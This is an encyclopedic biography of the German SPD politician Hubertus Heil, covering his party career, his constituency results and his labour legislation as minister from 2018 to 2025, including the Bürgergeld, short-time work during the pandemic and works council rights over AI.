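# Hubertus Heil: SPD politician and German Federal Minister of Labour, 2018–2025

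## Education, parliament and party office, 1972–2018

Hubertus Heil, born in Hildesheim on 3 November 1972, is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 1998 and was twice the SPD's general secretary, from 2005 to 2009 and for half of 2017. From March 2018 to May 2025 he was Federal Minister of Labour and Social Affairs, first under Angela Merkel of the conservative CDU and then under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz. In November 2026 he announced that he would stand for the SPD leadership.

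Every German chancellor since 1949 has come from the SPD or the CDU. Neither party can usually govern alone, and a coalition of the two, together with the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU, is known as a grand coalition. The SPD's general secretary runs the party organisation and its election campaigns under the party leader. The labour ministry (BMAS) is responsible for labour law, pensions and basic income support. Basic income support has divided the SPD for twenty years. In 2005 the government of the SPD chancellor Gerhard Schröder merged two existing benefits for unemployed people into one flat-rate, means-tested benefit, commonly known as Hartz IV. Many trade unionists and party members never forgave the change. Heil's law replacing Hartz IV with the Bürgergeld took effect only in 2023.

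### School, party work and a long degree

Heil became politically active in Peine, a steel town between Hanover and Braunschweig. He joined the SPD in 1988, while still at school, and chaired its youth wing, the Jusos, in the Braunschweig district from 1991 to 1995. According to the Bundesregierung's CV, *Hubertus Heil*, he completed his Abitur, the school-leaving examination that qualifies students for university, in 1992. He then did two years of civilian service, the alternative to military conscription, with a welfare association in Peine.

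In 1995 he enrolled at the University of Potsdam to study political science and sociology. From 1995 to 1997 he also managed the Arbeitsgemeinschaft für Arbeitnehmerfragen, the SPD's organisation for employees and trade unionists, which stands on the left of the party. In the same years he worked as an assistant to Heidrun Förster, a member of the Brandenburg state parliament. In 1998 he went to work for Eva Folta, a member of the Bundestag, and that autumn he won a Bundestag seat himself, at 25.

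Bundesregierung gives 1995 to 2006 as Heil's years of study. He finished his degree at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a state distance-learning university, rather than in Potsdam. By then he had been in parliament for eight years and general secretary of a governing party for some months. This order is unusual even for a professional politician, and it means that he has hardly worked outside politics. His ties to organised labour also come through the party and through union membership. The ministry's CV, BMAS's *Hubertus Heil*, lists the metalworkers' union IG Metall and IG BCE, the union for mining, chemicals and energy, but no job in industry.

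### The seat in Gifhorn–Peine

German voters cast one vote for a constituency candidate and another for a party list, so a politician can enter the Bundestag by winning a constituency or by ranking high enough on the party's list. Heil has won his constituency every time. KrimDok's *Heil, Hubertus 1972-*, a library record at the University of Tübingen, dates the start of his Bundestag membership to 26 October 1998 and lists eight consecutive terms.

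Gifhorn–Peine, in the east of Lower Saxony, was not a safe seat when Heil won it. According to the local weekly Hallo Wochenende, six men held the area's seat between 1949 and 1983, four from the SPD and two from the CDU. Engelbert Nelle of the CDU then held it for fifteen years, longer than anyone before him.

The official results in Statistisches Bundesamt's *Wahl zum 14. Deutschen Bundestag am 27. September 1998* (1998) give Heil, a newcomer, 53.4 percent of the first votes. SPD candidates averaged 43.8 percent nationally and 51.0 percent in Lower Saxony, 2.4 points below Heil. He was a good vote-winner, but the national comparison overstates how good, because the election made Schröder, Lower Saxony's premier, chancellor and the party's candidates did well across the state.

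Later results are better evidence of Heil's own support, because the trend by then was mostly against the SPD. The figures come from the state's statistics office, Statistik Niedersachsen. Its *Endgültige Ergebnisse und Vergleichszahlen im Wahlkreis Nr. 45 Gifhorn* (2025) gives those for 2025, its sheet on the 2021 election gives those for 2017 and 2021, and its sheet on the 2013 election gives those for 2009 and 2013. All are percentages of valid votes in the constituency.

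| Election | Heil, first votes | CDU candidate, first votes | SPD, second votes | CDU, second votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| 2013 | 43.2 | 42.1 | 36.1 | 40.2 |
| 2017 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| 2021 | 43.7 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 23.0 |
| 2025 | 33.9 | 27.9 | 23.9 | 27.5 |

In four of these five elections, the CDU received more party-list votes than the SPD in Gifhorn–Peine, but Heil still won the seat. In 2013 he beat the CDU candidate by only 1,891 votes. His share of the vote was between seven and eight percentage points higher than his party's for most of the period, and ten points higher in 2025.

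Some of that lead is tactical. In 2025 the Greens, the Left and the liberal FDP together took 5.7 points less on the first vote than on the second, and the new party BSW, with 3.8 percent of second votes, had no constituency candidate at all. The CDU's two shares were almost the same. So the likeliest reading is that supporters of small parties, whose own candidates could not win, lent Heil their first vote. Totals cannot prove who voted how, and they cannot separate liking for Heil from dislike of the CDU. (The 1998 figure also belongs to a slightly different area: the present boundaries date from 2002 and leave out two groups of municipalities in the east of the Gifhorn district.)

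According to BMAS, Heil was deputy chair of the SPD in both Peine and the Braunschweig district from 2001 to 2007, and became chair of the Braunschweig district in December 2009.

### Economic policy and telecommunications

Heil sat on the Bundestag's economic affairs committee from 1998 to 2005, while Gerhard Schröder was chancellor. From 2002 to 2004 he also belonged to the executive of the SPD's parliamentary group. Franz Müntefering chaired the group, and his quarrel with the party executive soon afterwards advanced Heil's career.

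In 2003 Heil became the SPD parliamentary group's spokesperson on telecommunications and postal services. One spokesperson covered both because both had belonged to the state post office, which Germany had broken up and privatised, and both needed a regulator to keep the former monopolies from shutting out competitors. He sat on the advisory board of that regulator, now the Federal Network Agency, until 2005. The Bundestag passed a new Telecommunications Act in 2004, while he was spokesperson.

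This was his first sustained contact with digital policy, but it was narrow. Telecommunications policy at the time dealt with network access, prices and licences, and hardly with how people worked on those networks. Still, when he became labour minister fifteen years later, he knew how a regulator deals with a dominant network company, which few labour ministers can have known. From 2009 he kept some connection to digital policy through his seat on the presidium of the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank concerned with technology and public policy.

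### General secretary by accident, 2005–2009

The SPD narrowly lost the election of September 2005 and began talks on a grand coalition under Merkel. Müntefering, now party leader, wanted his long-time aide Kajo Wasserhövel as general secretary. Andrea Nahles, a former head of the Jusos and a prominent figure on the party's left, stood against Wasserhövel. At the end of October the party executive nominated Nahles by 23 votes to 14.

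Müntefering took the vote as a loss of confidence and said he would not stand again as leader. The party suddenly needed a new leader in the middle of coalition negotiations, and turned to Matthias Platzeck, the premier of Brandenburg. Nahles, whom many blamed for the crisis, withdrew her candidacy. Platzeck then needed a general secretary whom neither camp would veto, and proposed Heil, who was 33, little known to the public, and had learned party work in Brandenburg.

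On 15 November 2005 the party congress elected Heil general secretary. He was unopposed but received only 61.2 percent of the vote, about 20 points less than his predecessor, Klaus Uwe Benneter. The result probably reflected the delegates' mood after two bad weeks more than their opinion of Heil, whom most of them can have known little about. But a general secretary has no government department or budget of his own, so his authority depends on the party's support, and Heil started with less of it than usual.

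The three people at the centre of this affair all later ran the labour ministry, Müntefering from that November, Nahles from 2013 and Heil after her.

In his youth-wing days, Heil had a reputation as an undogmatic reform socialist, on the left but outside its more doctrinaire groups. By 2005 the label had changed to "Netzwerker" (networker), the title Günter Bannas gave an article on him that year in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, as Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Heil, Hubertus* (2026) records. In the SPD of those years, the word also meant a member of the Netzwerk Berlin, a circle of mostly younger members of the Bundestag who wanted to belong neither to the parliamentary left nor to the Seeheimer Kreis, the group of the party's right. Heil was also a publisher of *Berliner Republik*, the magazine close to that circle. This position was useful for a compromise candidate, but it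 also left him open to a charge that has followed him since. Schulze (2026), in *Hubertus Heil kandidiert für SPD-Vorsitz*, a profile in the Berlin daily *taz*, still asks whether Heil knows what he stands for.

His main work as general secretary was overseeing the drafting of the Hamburg Programme, which the party adopted in October 2007. It was a basic programme, which sets out what the party believes and, unlike an election manifesto, is supposed to last for decades. The previous one dated from December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall came down. The new text kept "democratic socialism" as the party's guiding idea, which mattered to the left. It also called for a "preventive" welfare state, one that spends early on education, training and health to keep people out of need, as well as paying benefits to those already in it. After Hartz IV, both sides of the party could accept this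 formula, one reading it as a promise to invest in people and the other as a defence of the reforms.

Platzeck gave up the party leadership in 2006 after a few months. His successor, Kurt Beck, left in 2008, and Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then foreign minister, filled in until a party congress elected Müntefering, whose earlier departure had given Heil his job. Müntefering brought back Wasserhövel as the party's federal manager and put him in charge of the 2009 campaign.

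The SPD won 23.0 percent of the vote in the federal election of September 2009, down from 34.2 percent four years earlier and its worst federal result up to then. The CDU, CSU and FDP had a majority without it. Two days after the election, Heil announced that he would step down as general secretary in November. It is hard to say how much he was to blame for the defeat. Wasserhövel ran the campaign, Steinmeier was the candidate for chancellor, and the party had spent four years as Merkel's junior partner and still faced resentment over Hartz IV, but a general secretary is held responsible for the result regardless. Nahles succeeded Heil in the office she had given up in 2005.

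### Deputy chair of the parliamentary group, 2009–2017

In October 2009 Heil became one of the deputy chairs of the SPD's parliamentary group. He held the post for almost eight years, under Steinmeier until 2013 and then under Thomas Oppermann. During the first four years, when the SPD was in opposition, he sat on the group's working parties on energy and on municipal policy. He rejoined the party's executive in 2011.

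In May 2012 Heil made a proposal that points towards his later work. He called for a special panel in the Federal Chancellery to deal with shortages of skilled labour, with seats for industry, the unions, the federal labour agency and regional and municipal associations. German governments like to consult employers and unions in this way before they legislate on labour policy. When the SPD negotiated its return to government in 2013, Heil led its side of the working group on economic affairs, opposite Ilse Aigner of the CSU. After four years in opposition, he spent the next four defending the coalition's programme in parliament.

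### Back for the Schulz campaign, 2017

Heil's second term as general secretary also began with a vacancy. Katarina Barley left the post to become federal family minister at the start of June 2017, less than four months before a federal election. Martin Schulz, the SPD's leader and candidate for chancellor, asked Heil to take over on an acting basis. Heil organised the campaign and contributed to the manifesto.

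Schulz had lifted the party in the polls at the beginning of the year, but this gain had disappeared by the time Heil took over. In May the SPD had also lost North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state and a traditional stronghold. On 24 September it won 20.5 percent, even less than in 2009. Heil had now been general secretary during two record defeats, though the second is weaker evidence against him because the campaign's candidate and main themes were already fixed when he took over. He left the post in December and was succeeded by Lars Klingbeil, who is also from Lower Saxony. *Heil tritt an* (Münch and Wegener, 2026) describes Heil as Klingbeil's long-standing rival.

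According to BMAS, Heil became deputy chair of the parliamentary group again in the same month. Schulz had ruled out another grand coalition on election night, but Merkel's talks with the Greens and the FDP collapsed in November, and the SPD agreed to negotiate. Heil and Manuela Schwesig led the SPD's negotiations on education. He had not been the party's negotiator on labour, and his experience until then was in economic policy and party management. On 14 March 2018 he took over the labour ministry from Barley, who had been acting minister since Nahles left to lead the parliamentary group.

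## Social and labour law as minister, 2018–2025

On 9 March 2018, five days after SPD members approved another grand coalition, the party presented its six ministers. According to DW's *Germany's SPD announces its new ministers* (2018), Andrea Nahles praised Heil's experience in education and labour policy. He had less experience in labour policy than in education.

The labour ministry had the government's largest budget, about 130 billion euros. A minister has little say over most of it, because the largest item, the federal subsidy to the pension insurance, is set by statute. A labour minister therefore has to make changes through legislation.

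### Parcel drivers

Online shopping had brought parcel firms more work than their own staff could handle, and some firms passed nearly all of it to subcontractors. Customs officers, who police undeclared work in Germany, regularly found subcontractors that paid less than the minimum wage or failed to pay social insurance contributions. The driver at the end of a chain of subcontractors was often self-employed only on paper.

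Since 23 November 2019, parcel firms have been liable for social insurance contributions that their subcontractors fail to pay. A firm escapes this liability if the subcontractor has certificates from its health insurers showing that it pays reliably, or has passed an official suitability check. Similar rules had applied to construction since 2002 and to the meat industry since 2017. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Nachunternehmerhaftung* (2019), the bill as it went to parliament, estimated that the rule would affect 8,000 firms with about 240,000 employees and cost business 8 million euros a year, mostly for extra payroll records. The coalition's members of parliament then narrowed the bill by exempting transport that already needs a haulage licence and lifting the record-keeping duty for subcontractors with a valid certificate.

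The law has produced very few claims. In the government's evaluation for parliament (Bundesregierung 2023), the health insurers reported ten cases up to June 2023, worth about 100,000 euros in total. Their association saw the low number as a sign that parcel firms now choose subcontractors who pay their social security contributions. But it also said liability cases are extremely hard to detect, because insurers learn who works for whom almost only from pension insurance audits.

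Some evidence suggests that the law had a deterrent effect. One insurer issued 3,882 certificates to courier and delivery firms in 2022, up from 2,378 in 2020. Jobs with full social insurance in postal and courier services rose by 14 percent between autumn 2019 and the end of 2022. But online shopping also boomed in those years because of the pandemic, and the government conceded that it could not isolate the law's effect. It nevertheless declared the aim achieved. Many of the bodies it consulted reported that breaches of labour and safety law had continued, since the liability covers only social contributions.

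The rule was due to expire at the end of 2025. That October, the Bundestag's labour committee recommended making it permanent. Only the far-right AfD opposed this (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales*, 2025).

### The basic pension

German pensions follow earnings closely, so people who worked for decades on low pay could retire on little more than someone who had hardly worked. The 2018 coalition agreement promised them a means-tested supplement. In February 2019 Heil proposed dropping the means test. He argued that people who had worked all their lives had earned the money and should not have to disclose their savings to a welfare office. The CDU and CSU replied that the state would then also top up the small pensions of people with wealthy spouses.

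The November 2019 compromise on the basic pension included an income test but no asset test. Pensioners receive the full supplement on a monthly income of up to 1,250 euros, or 1,950 euros for couples, and less above that. Tax offices send the income data to the pension insurance, so nobody has to apply. The law took effect in January 2021, but the first notices went out only in July because the data exchange was laborious to set up.

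The supplement requires at least 33 years of employment, child-raising or care, and reaches its full rate at 35. A year at average earnings gives one pension point, worth 34.19 euros a month in western Germany at the start of 2021. Someone who earned half the average for 35 years has 0.5 points per year. The law doubles this figure up to a limit of 0.8, which adds 0.3 points. It then reduces that addition by an eighth. The supplement is therefore 0.2625 points for each of the 35 years, or about 314 euros a month.

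Few people receive close to that sum. The government expected about 1.3 million people to receive an average of about 75 euros. Heil had originally wanted to reach about three million, so the income test excluded more than half of them.

### Short-time work in the pandemic

In March 2020 the government closed much of the economy. Heil told the Bundestag that he could not promise to save every job but that the government would fight for each one (Bundesregierung, 2020). His main instrument was short-time work (Kurzarbeit), a long-standing scheme in which a firm cuts hours instead of jobs and the Federal Employment Agency replaces part of the lost pay. The government made access to the scheme easier and refunded the social contributions that employers owe on the lost hours.

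The normal benefit is 60 percent of lost net pay, or 67 percent for employees with children. In May 2020 the coalition added two higher steps. *Weisung 202005010 vom 28.05.2020* (2020), the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's instruction to its offices, gives the rates as 70 and 77 percent from the fourth month and 80 and 87 percent from the seventh. The higher rates applied only in months when the employee lost at least half of their usual pay.

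Take an employee without children who normally takes home 2,000 euros and whose hours fall by half. The employer still pays 1,000 euros, and the benefit replaces part of the missing 1,000:

| Month of short-time work | Rate | Benefit in euros | Total net income in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 60 percent | 600 | 1,600 |
| 4 to 6 | 70 percent | 700 | 1,700 |
| From 7 | 80 percent | 800 | 1,800 |

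The example simplifies the tax. Tax rates rise with income, so half the gross pay leaves somewhat more than half the net pay. The agency also uses standardised net amounts, as Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Kurzarbeitergeld* (2020) explains, so real totals differ a little from those in the example.

Nearly 6 million people received the short-time work benefit in April and May 2020, more than one in six employees with social insurance, compared with a peak of about 1.4 million in the financial crisis. Economic output fell by 4.1 percent in 2020 but employment by only 0.7 percent, according to Walwei (2026), *Instrumente der Arbeitsmarkt- und Wirtschaftspolitik während der Corona-Pandemie*, a statement to a Bundestag inquiry. Short-time work accounted for about 60 percent of the reduction in working hours. Walwei is a former deputy director of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which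 belongs to the Federal Employment Agency, but he also has criticisms. He notes that some firms took money for jobs they would have kept anyway, though he could not say how many. He also notes that the agency spent reserves built from contributions on a crisis that had nothing to do with the labour market, and then lacked them when the war in Ukraine hit the economy.

The scheme left out most of the self-employed and people in "mini-jobs", small jobs without unemployment insurance. Temporary workers and unskilled staff lost more than others. The higher rates did not depend on need, so well-paid employees received them too. In August 2020 the coalition's leaders extended these rates to the end of 2021 for people already on short-time work by March 2021 (Koalitionsausschuss 2020).

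### Slaughterhouses and supply chains

Heil had copied the liability rule for parcel firms partly from the meat industry, where it had not worked well. Large slaughterhouses left much of the killing and cutting to subcontractors, who brought workers from Romania, Bulgaria and Poland and often housed them in crowded flats. In 2019 inspectors in North Rhine-Westphalia found serious safety failings in 26 of 30 large plants. In June 2020 more than 1,500 workers at the Tönnies plant in Rheda-Wiedenbrück tested positive for the coronavirus. The cabinet had already agreed on the outline of a law in May, after earlier outbreaks, but the Tönnies outbreak made it much harder for the industry to stop the law.

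This time Heil banned the arrangement altogether. Since January 2021 meat companies may use only their own employees for slaughtering, cutting and processing, and since April 2021 the ban has covered agency workers too. The law also requires electronic recording of working time and sets minimum standards for workers' housing. The industry argued that it needed outside labour for seasonal peaks such as the barbecue season. The CDU and CSU obtained an exception that allowed agency work in processing until March 2024, provided a collective agreement covered it. Butchers with fewer than 50 employees are exempt.

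The Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the ban before it took effect. It is harder to say whether the law would allow the same ban in other industries, because it restricts how a company may organise its business. Kärcher and Walser examine this question under constitutional and European law in *Durchsetzung von Arbeitsrecht*. The question also remains a political one, since the Left party called in 2025 for the same direct-employment rule in parcel delivery.

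The supply chain law of June 2021 extended the idea of responsibility for contractors beyond Germany. The government had first asked large companies to check voluntarily for human rights abuses among their suppliers, but fewer than one in five did so adequately, according to its own 2020 survey. Heil and the development minister, Gerd Müller of the CSU, then pressed for a law. The economics minister, Peter Altmaier of the CDU, resisted it on behalf of business.

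The law applied from 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000, roughly 4,800 firms by the government's estimate. Companies must look for risks such as child labour and forced labour in their own operations and at their direct suppliers, act on what they find and run a complaints procedure. They need to act on indirect suppliers only when they have concrete indications of abuse. A federal office can fine the largest companies up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

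Altmaier did keep the law from creating a new right for victims to claim damages, so enforcement depends mainly on the federal office. Business associations still complained that the paperwork was excessive and that large companies passed their questionnaires down to small suppliers. The coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD that took office in May 2025 agreed to replace the law with a leaner one based on the European directive.

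### Reappointment and the 12-euro minimum wage

In December 2021 Scholz formed a coalition with the Greens and the FDP, and Heil was the only minister to keep the same ministry. DW's *Social Democrats announce ministers for new government* (2021) lists his tasks as reorganising unemployment benefits, introducing a minimum wage of 12 euros and keeping pensions stable. Heil also promised better pay for care workers. The SPD had campaigned on all of this, and a newcomer would have needed months to learn the ministry. Scholz, a former labour minister, had worked with Heil in Merkel's cabinet for almost four years.

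Raising the minimum wage was the quickest promise to keep. It rose from 10.45 to 12 euros an hour on 1 October 2022, and the ministry estimated that 6.2 million workers would benefit. Employers objected more to the procedure than to the amount. Since 2015, a commission of employers' and unions' representatives with an independent chair had proposed each increase, to keep wages out of election campaigns. This time the Bundestag set the increase itself, less than a year after an election in which the SPD had promised 12 euros.

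Heil called the Bundestag's minimum wage increase a one-off correction and left future increases to the commission. This answered part of the objection to the intervention, but the intervention had weakened the commission's practice of deciding by consensus. In June 2023 the chair and the employers outvoted the unions for the first time and set the minimum wage at 12.41 euros for 2024. The unions complained that the majority had ignored the Bundestag's increase and calculated the new rate from the old 10.45 euros.

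### From Hartz IV to the Bürgergeld

Heil's largest reform, and the one the SPD had waited for longest, was the Bürgergeld, which replaced Hartz IV in January 2023. Some of its provisions took effect that July. The Federal Constitutional Court had already forced part of the change in November 2019, when it ruled that job centres could not cut Hartz IV benefits by more than 30 percent for a breach of duty under the existing rules.

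| | Hartz IV | Bürgergeld as introduced in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monthly rate, single adult | 449 euros in 2022 | 502 euros, then 563 from 2024 |
| Cut for refusing a job or course | 30, 60, then 100 percent; at most 30 after the 2019 ruling | 10, 20, then 30 percent |
| Training | Placement in a job came first | No general priority for placement; 150 euros a month extra for training towards a qualification |
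| Amount kept from gross earnings of 1,000 euros | 280 euros | 328 euros |

Housing costs come on top of the standard rate. Under Hartz IV, job centres were supposed to place people quickly, and many unskilled recipients took short-lived jobs and soon claimed benefits again. With the training rules, Heil wanted these recipients to finish a qualification first, even if that kept them on the benefit for longer.

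His bill had gone further, with a six-month "trust period" almost without sanctions and an exemption for savings of 60,000 euros for the first two years. The CDU and CSU blocked it in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The compromise of November 2022 removed the trust period and cut the exemption to 40,000 euros for one year. Most of the CDU and CSU then voted for the law, but the parties later campaigned against it.

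Their campaign gained force in January 2024, when the standard rate rose by 12 percent. Critics said the benefit had become too generous and that people in low-paid jobs would be better off quitting. Heil answered that the increase made up for inflation under a formula the CDU and CSU had accepted, and that people who work always have more than people who do not, thanks to the minimum wage, housing benefit and the supplement for children. He was right about the arithmetic, provided that low earners claim the benefits they are entitled to. But the last row of the table weakens his case, because someone on the benefit who earns 1,000 euros is only 328 euros better off, and just 48 euros of that came from the reform.

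Schäfer (2025), an economist at the employer-funded German Economic Institute, argues that the law weakened the demands on recipients so much that temporary help began to resemble a basic income with few conditions.

Research partly supports the critics. Moves from the benefit into work fell after 2023, but so did vacancies. In the slides *Bürgergeld*, the IAB economist Weber (2025) separates the effect of the reform from that of the downturn by also looking at people on unemployment insurance, whose benefits the reform did not change. In a 2024 paper, Weber estimated that the reform had reduced moves into work by nearly 6 percent, a real effect but much smaller than the political argument would suggest. Fitzenberger, Hohmeyer and Prümer (2026), in *Integrationsquoten in der Grundsicherung*, leave out recipients who came with the refugee migration since the mid-2010s and still find that the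 rate of moves into work was falling both before and after the reform, so the Bürgergeld cannot explain the whole decline.

Heil never won over the public, or even the people who ran the benefit. In surveys reported by IAB (2025), about 70 percent of job centre staff, and a similar share of the overall workforce, thought recipients gained nothing financially by taking a job. About 88 percent of new sanctions were for missed appointments. Outright refusals of work were rarer than the debate implied, though a job centre can record a refusal only if it has a job to offer. The official evaluation might settle more of this. According to IAB, the evaluation's final report is due in December 2026.

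Heil himself began to tighten the rules. In October 2023 he started the "Job-Turbo", a programme to get refugees, above all Ukrainians, into work soon after their language course. According to Marbach, job centres contacted them about every six weeks for six months, and refugees continued language training while working. From March 2024 job centres could withdraw the whole standard rate for up to two months from people who persistently refused work. The coalition agreed on further sanctions that summer but broke up before passing them.

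The next government went much further, and Heil's SPD successor, Bärbel Bas, had to draft the bill. Portal Sozialpolitik's *Übersicht zu den wesentlichen Änderungen eines Dreizehnten Gesetzes* (2025) summarises the version the cabinet adopted on 17 December 2025. The bill renamed the benefit Grundsicherungsgeld (roughly "basic security money"), restored the priority for quick placement, and obliged recipients to work as much as they reasonably can to support themselves, which for single people usually means full time. Most of it was to apply from 1 July 2026. A 2026 study by Fitzenberger and colleagues already lists "Bürgergeld" among the benefit's former names. The standard rate stayed at 563 euros in 2025 and 2026.

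### The pension package that lapsed

Heil's last large project concerned the pension level, which compares the pension of someone who earned the average wage for 45 years with current average earnings. His first pension law, in 2018, guaranteed a level of 48 percent until 2025. Without a new guarantee, the level would fall as the large generation born in the 1960s retired, because fewer contributors would have to support more pensioners.

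In March 2024 Heil and the finance minister, FDP leader Christian Lindner, presented a pension package. It would keep the pension level at 48 percent until 2039, as the SPD wanted, and create a state fund, as the FDP wanted. The fund, financed mainly by borrowing and invested in the capital markets, was to hold 200 billion euros by the mid-2030s and use its returns to slow the rise in contributions. The government still expected the contribution rate to climb from 18.6 percent of wages to 22.3 percent by 2035. Many FDP members of parliament thought this unfair to younger workers and demanded changes, although Lindner had negotiated the deal.

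The cabinet approved the bill in May and the Bundestag debated it in September, but the coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024 before a final vote. In December 2025 the Bundestag passed a successor, which guarantees the 48 percent only until 2031 and omits Lindner's fund.

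## How digital work and AI became part of the minister's job

The labour ministry had taken up digital work before Heil arrived. In 2015 Andrea Nahles, then the minister, started a consultation called "Work 4.0" in response to "Industry 4.0", the government's slogan for promoting networked factories. Her ministry set out its questions in a green paper, discussed them with companies, unions and researchers for almost two years, and published its conclusions in a white paper at the end of 2016. Its proposals included a right to further training, a law on employee data and pension insurance for the self-employed. Hardly any of this was law when Heil took office in March 2018, and much of what he attempted on digital work over the next seven years had already been proposed under Nahles.

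### The Policy Lab

In October 2018 Heil's ministry set up a permanent staff for digital work and AI, called the Policy Lab (Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft). It opened with twelve people in one large room that had previously housed an exhibition on the history of the welfare state. The Lab was meant to spot technological changes early and work out what they meant for labour law and social insurance. Officials also used it to try out new ways of working.

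German ministries normally consist of small units, each responsible for a fixed subject. The Lab had three teams divided by skill (analysis, policy design and communication), and each project drew on all three. *Soziale Innovationen als Paradigma* (2021), by Zirden, Schönstein and colleagues, defends keeping the Lab inside the ministry, arguing that separate innovation units often produce ideas that do not fit the law or the administration. The writers worked at the Lab, so they are not neutral, but they also describe an episode that reflects poorly on the ministry.

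In 2018, food delivery riders invited Heil to a demonstration for better pay and a contribution to the cost of their bicycles, rainwear and phones. The Lab drafted talking points for him and, as usual, sent them to every department concerned. Between them, the departments deleted the entire text. Each had concluded that the riders' problems fell outside the rules it was responsible for, because labour law and social insurance mainly protect employees and these riders counted as self-employed. The ministry then took more than a year to agree on a position.

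After the 2021 election Heil turned the Lab into a full department with the power to draft laws. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a digital committee meeting, records criticism from two opposition members. Marc Biadacz of the CDU said it all sounded like a bloated bureaucracy, and Ana Dujić, who ran the department, answered that it had only three teams. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party said she had counted 17 texts on AI on the Lab's website but only five on employee data, the latest of them three and a half years old. Dujić replied that AI dominated the debate at the time and that work on the other subjects continued.

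### The AI strategy and the AI Observatory

The federal government presented its AI strategy on 15 November 2018, a few weeks after the Lab opened, and promised three billion euros by 2025. The research, economics and labour ministries jointly led the strategy. The Lab did much of the labour ministry's part, which concerned the effects of AI on work and society.

The labour ministry shared the lead equally with the research and economics ministries but had far less money for the strategy. According to Bundesregierung (2019), a reply to the Greens in parliament, the three ministries' own budgets for 2019 contained about 92 million euros for it. The research ministry had 61.5 million, the economics ministry 29.9 million and the labour ministry 0.84 million, less than one percent of the total. Another 50 million euros was frozen until the ministries agreed on how to divide it. The Greens criticised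 the whole strategy as vague, without clear priorities, dates or measures of success.

The labour ministry's most visible project under the strategy was the AI Observatory, part of the Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society. The government had planned it for 2019, but Heil's ministry did not open it until 3 March 2020. In its invitation, the Policy Lab described the observatory's task as anticipating the effects of AI on work and identifying where the government needed to act.

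The digital industry association Bitkom (2020) welcomed the project with a reservation. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, said on opening day that the debate needed more facts, but that Germany had enough people warning about AI and too few doing things with it. He said sensible rules could come only from trying out applications and observing the results.

The Observatory and the Lab did a good deal of practical work with companies. Bundesregierung's *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025), a reply to the AfD, lists guides for introducing AI in a firm, online courses on data quality, a test employees can use to assess their own AI skills, and a long-term survey of public attitudes. In 2021 more than 80 experts took part in a series of seven discussions. Social insurance bodies and other agencies under the ministry met 23 times between 2021 and 2025 to discuss their own use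 of AI, and had agreed on guidelines for it by 2023. The partners included Siemens, the insurer AXA, IG Metall and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

The largest programme was the AI Studios, where managers, employees and works councils could try out AI applications such as planning work on a building site. There were studios in Munich and Stuttgart, and two vans served firms elsewhere. By the end of 2024 they had reached more than 2,300 firms at 250 events, almost exactly the target Dujić had given the digital committee a year earlier. The number of firms is respectable for a small programme, but it only measures contact with the studios and doesn't show that these firms went on to introduce AI any better than others.

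The 0.84 million euro budget covered all the ministry's AI measures in the year before the Observatory opened, so it cannot be used to estimate what the Observatory cost.

Both bodies continued after Heil left office. The OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025), an entry in a database of government AI projects, listed the Observatory as active in July 2025. In August the government told the AfD that the Observatory was a central part of its AI policy on work. In 2026 the ministry's department for digital work appeared with Heil's successor Bas at the Berlin digital conference re:publica, according to re:publica's *Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs*.

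### AI in the works council law

The Works Council Modernisation Act, in force since 18 June 2021, was the first of Heil's labour laws to give employees' representatives explicit rights on AI. A works council is elected by a firm's employees and has legal rights to be informed and consulted, and some matters require its consent. Heil mainly wanted to make works councils easier to set up, because only about one in ten eligible firms had one. His draft title included the word "strengthening", which the CDU and CSU disliked and which was later dropped.

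AI appears in three places in the amended law:

- **Outside experts.** A works council can call in an expert at the employer's expense, but normally has to show that it needs one. If it has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now takes the need for granted. The two sides must still agree on the person, the task and the fee.
- **Information during planning.** An employer must tell the works council about planned working methods in good time and discuss their effects on employees. The law now states that this includes the use of AI. Since the older wording already covered technical systems, this is mostly a clarification.
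- **Selection guidelines.** Rules on whom a firm hires, transfers or dismisses need the works council's consent. This now also applies expressly when the employer uses AI to draw up the rules.

If a manufacturer with 600 employees wants to use software to sort job applications, it has to inform the works council while it is still planning, before it buys a system. The works council can then bring in a computer scientist without having to show that it needs one. If the software has learned from the firm's past hiring decisions and the expert finds that it marks down people with career gaps, the works council can refuse to consent to guidelines that contain this criterion. A conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides if the two sides cannot agree. Because the plant has more than 500 employees, the works council can also demand guidelines on its own initiative. It can object to an appointment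 if the company hires someone in breach of the agreed guidelines.

The outcome is less clear if the software produces a ranking and nobody has written down any criteria. The employer could then argue that there is no guideline to consent to, only a tool that helps a recruiter. The law also does not define AI, and its strongest right, consent, covers only selection guidelines. For other uses, works councils still rely mainly on a 1972 rule that requires their consent to technology capable of monitoring employees. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

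Heil's ministry also tried to protect such national rules at European level. During the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the German government asked for a clause allowing member states to go further in labour law, as Dujić told the digital committee. The final regulation, adopted in 2024, includes such a clause, which lets countries keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

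### Working from home

Heil got much less than he wanted on working from home. In October 2020, when millions of people were already doing it because of the pandemic, he proposed a legal right to 24 days of home working a year for full-time employees whose jobs allowed it. Merkel's Chancellery stopped the draft before other ministries could formally discuss it. Employers said that firms had managed well without a law and knew best which work could be done remotely. The coalition agreement also gave the CDU and CSU a good argument against the proposal, because it promised a legal framework for mobile work but no right to it.

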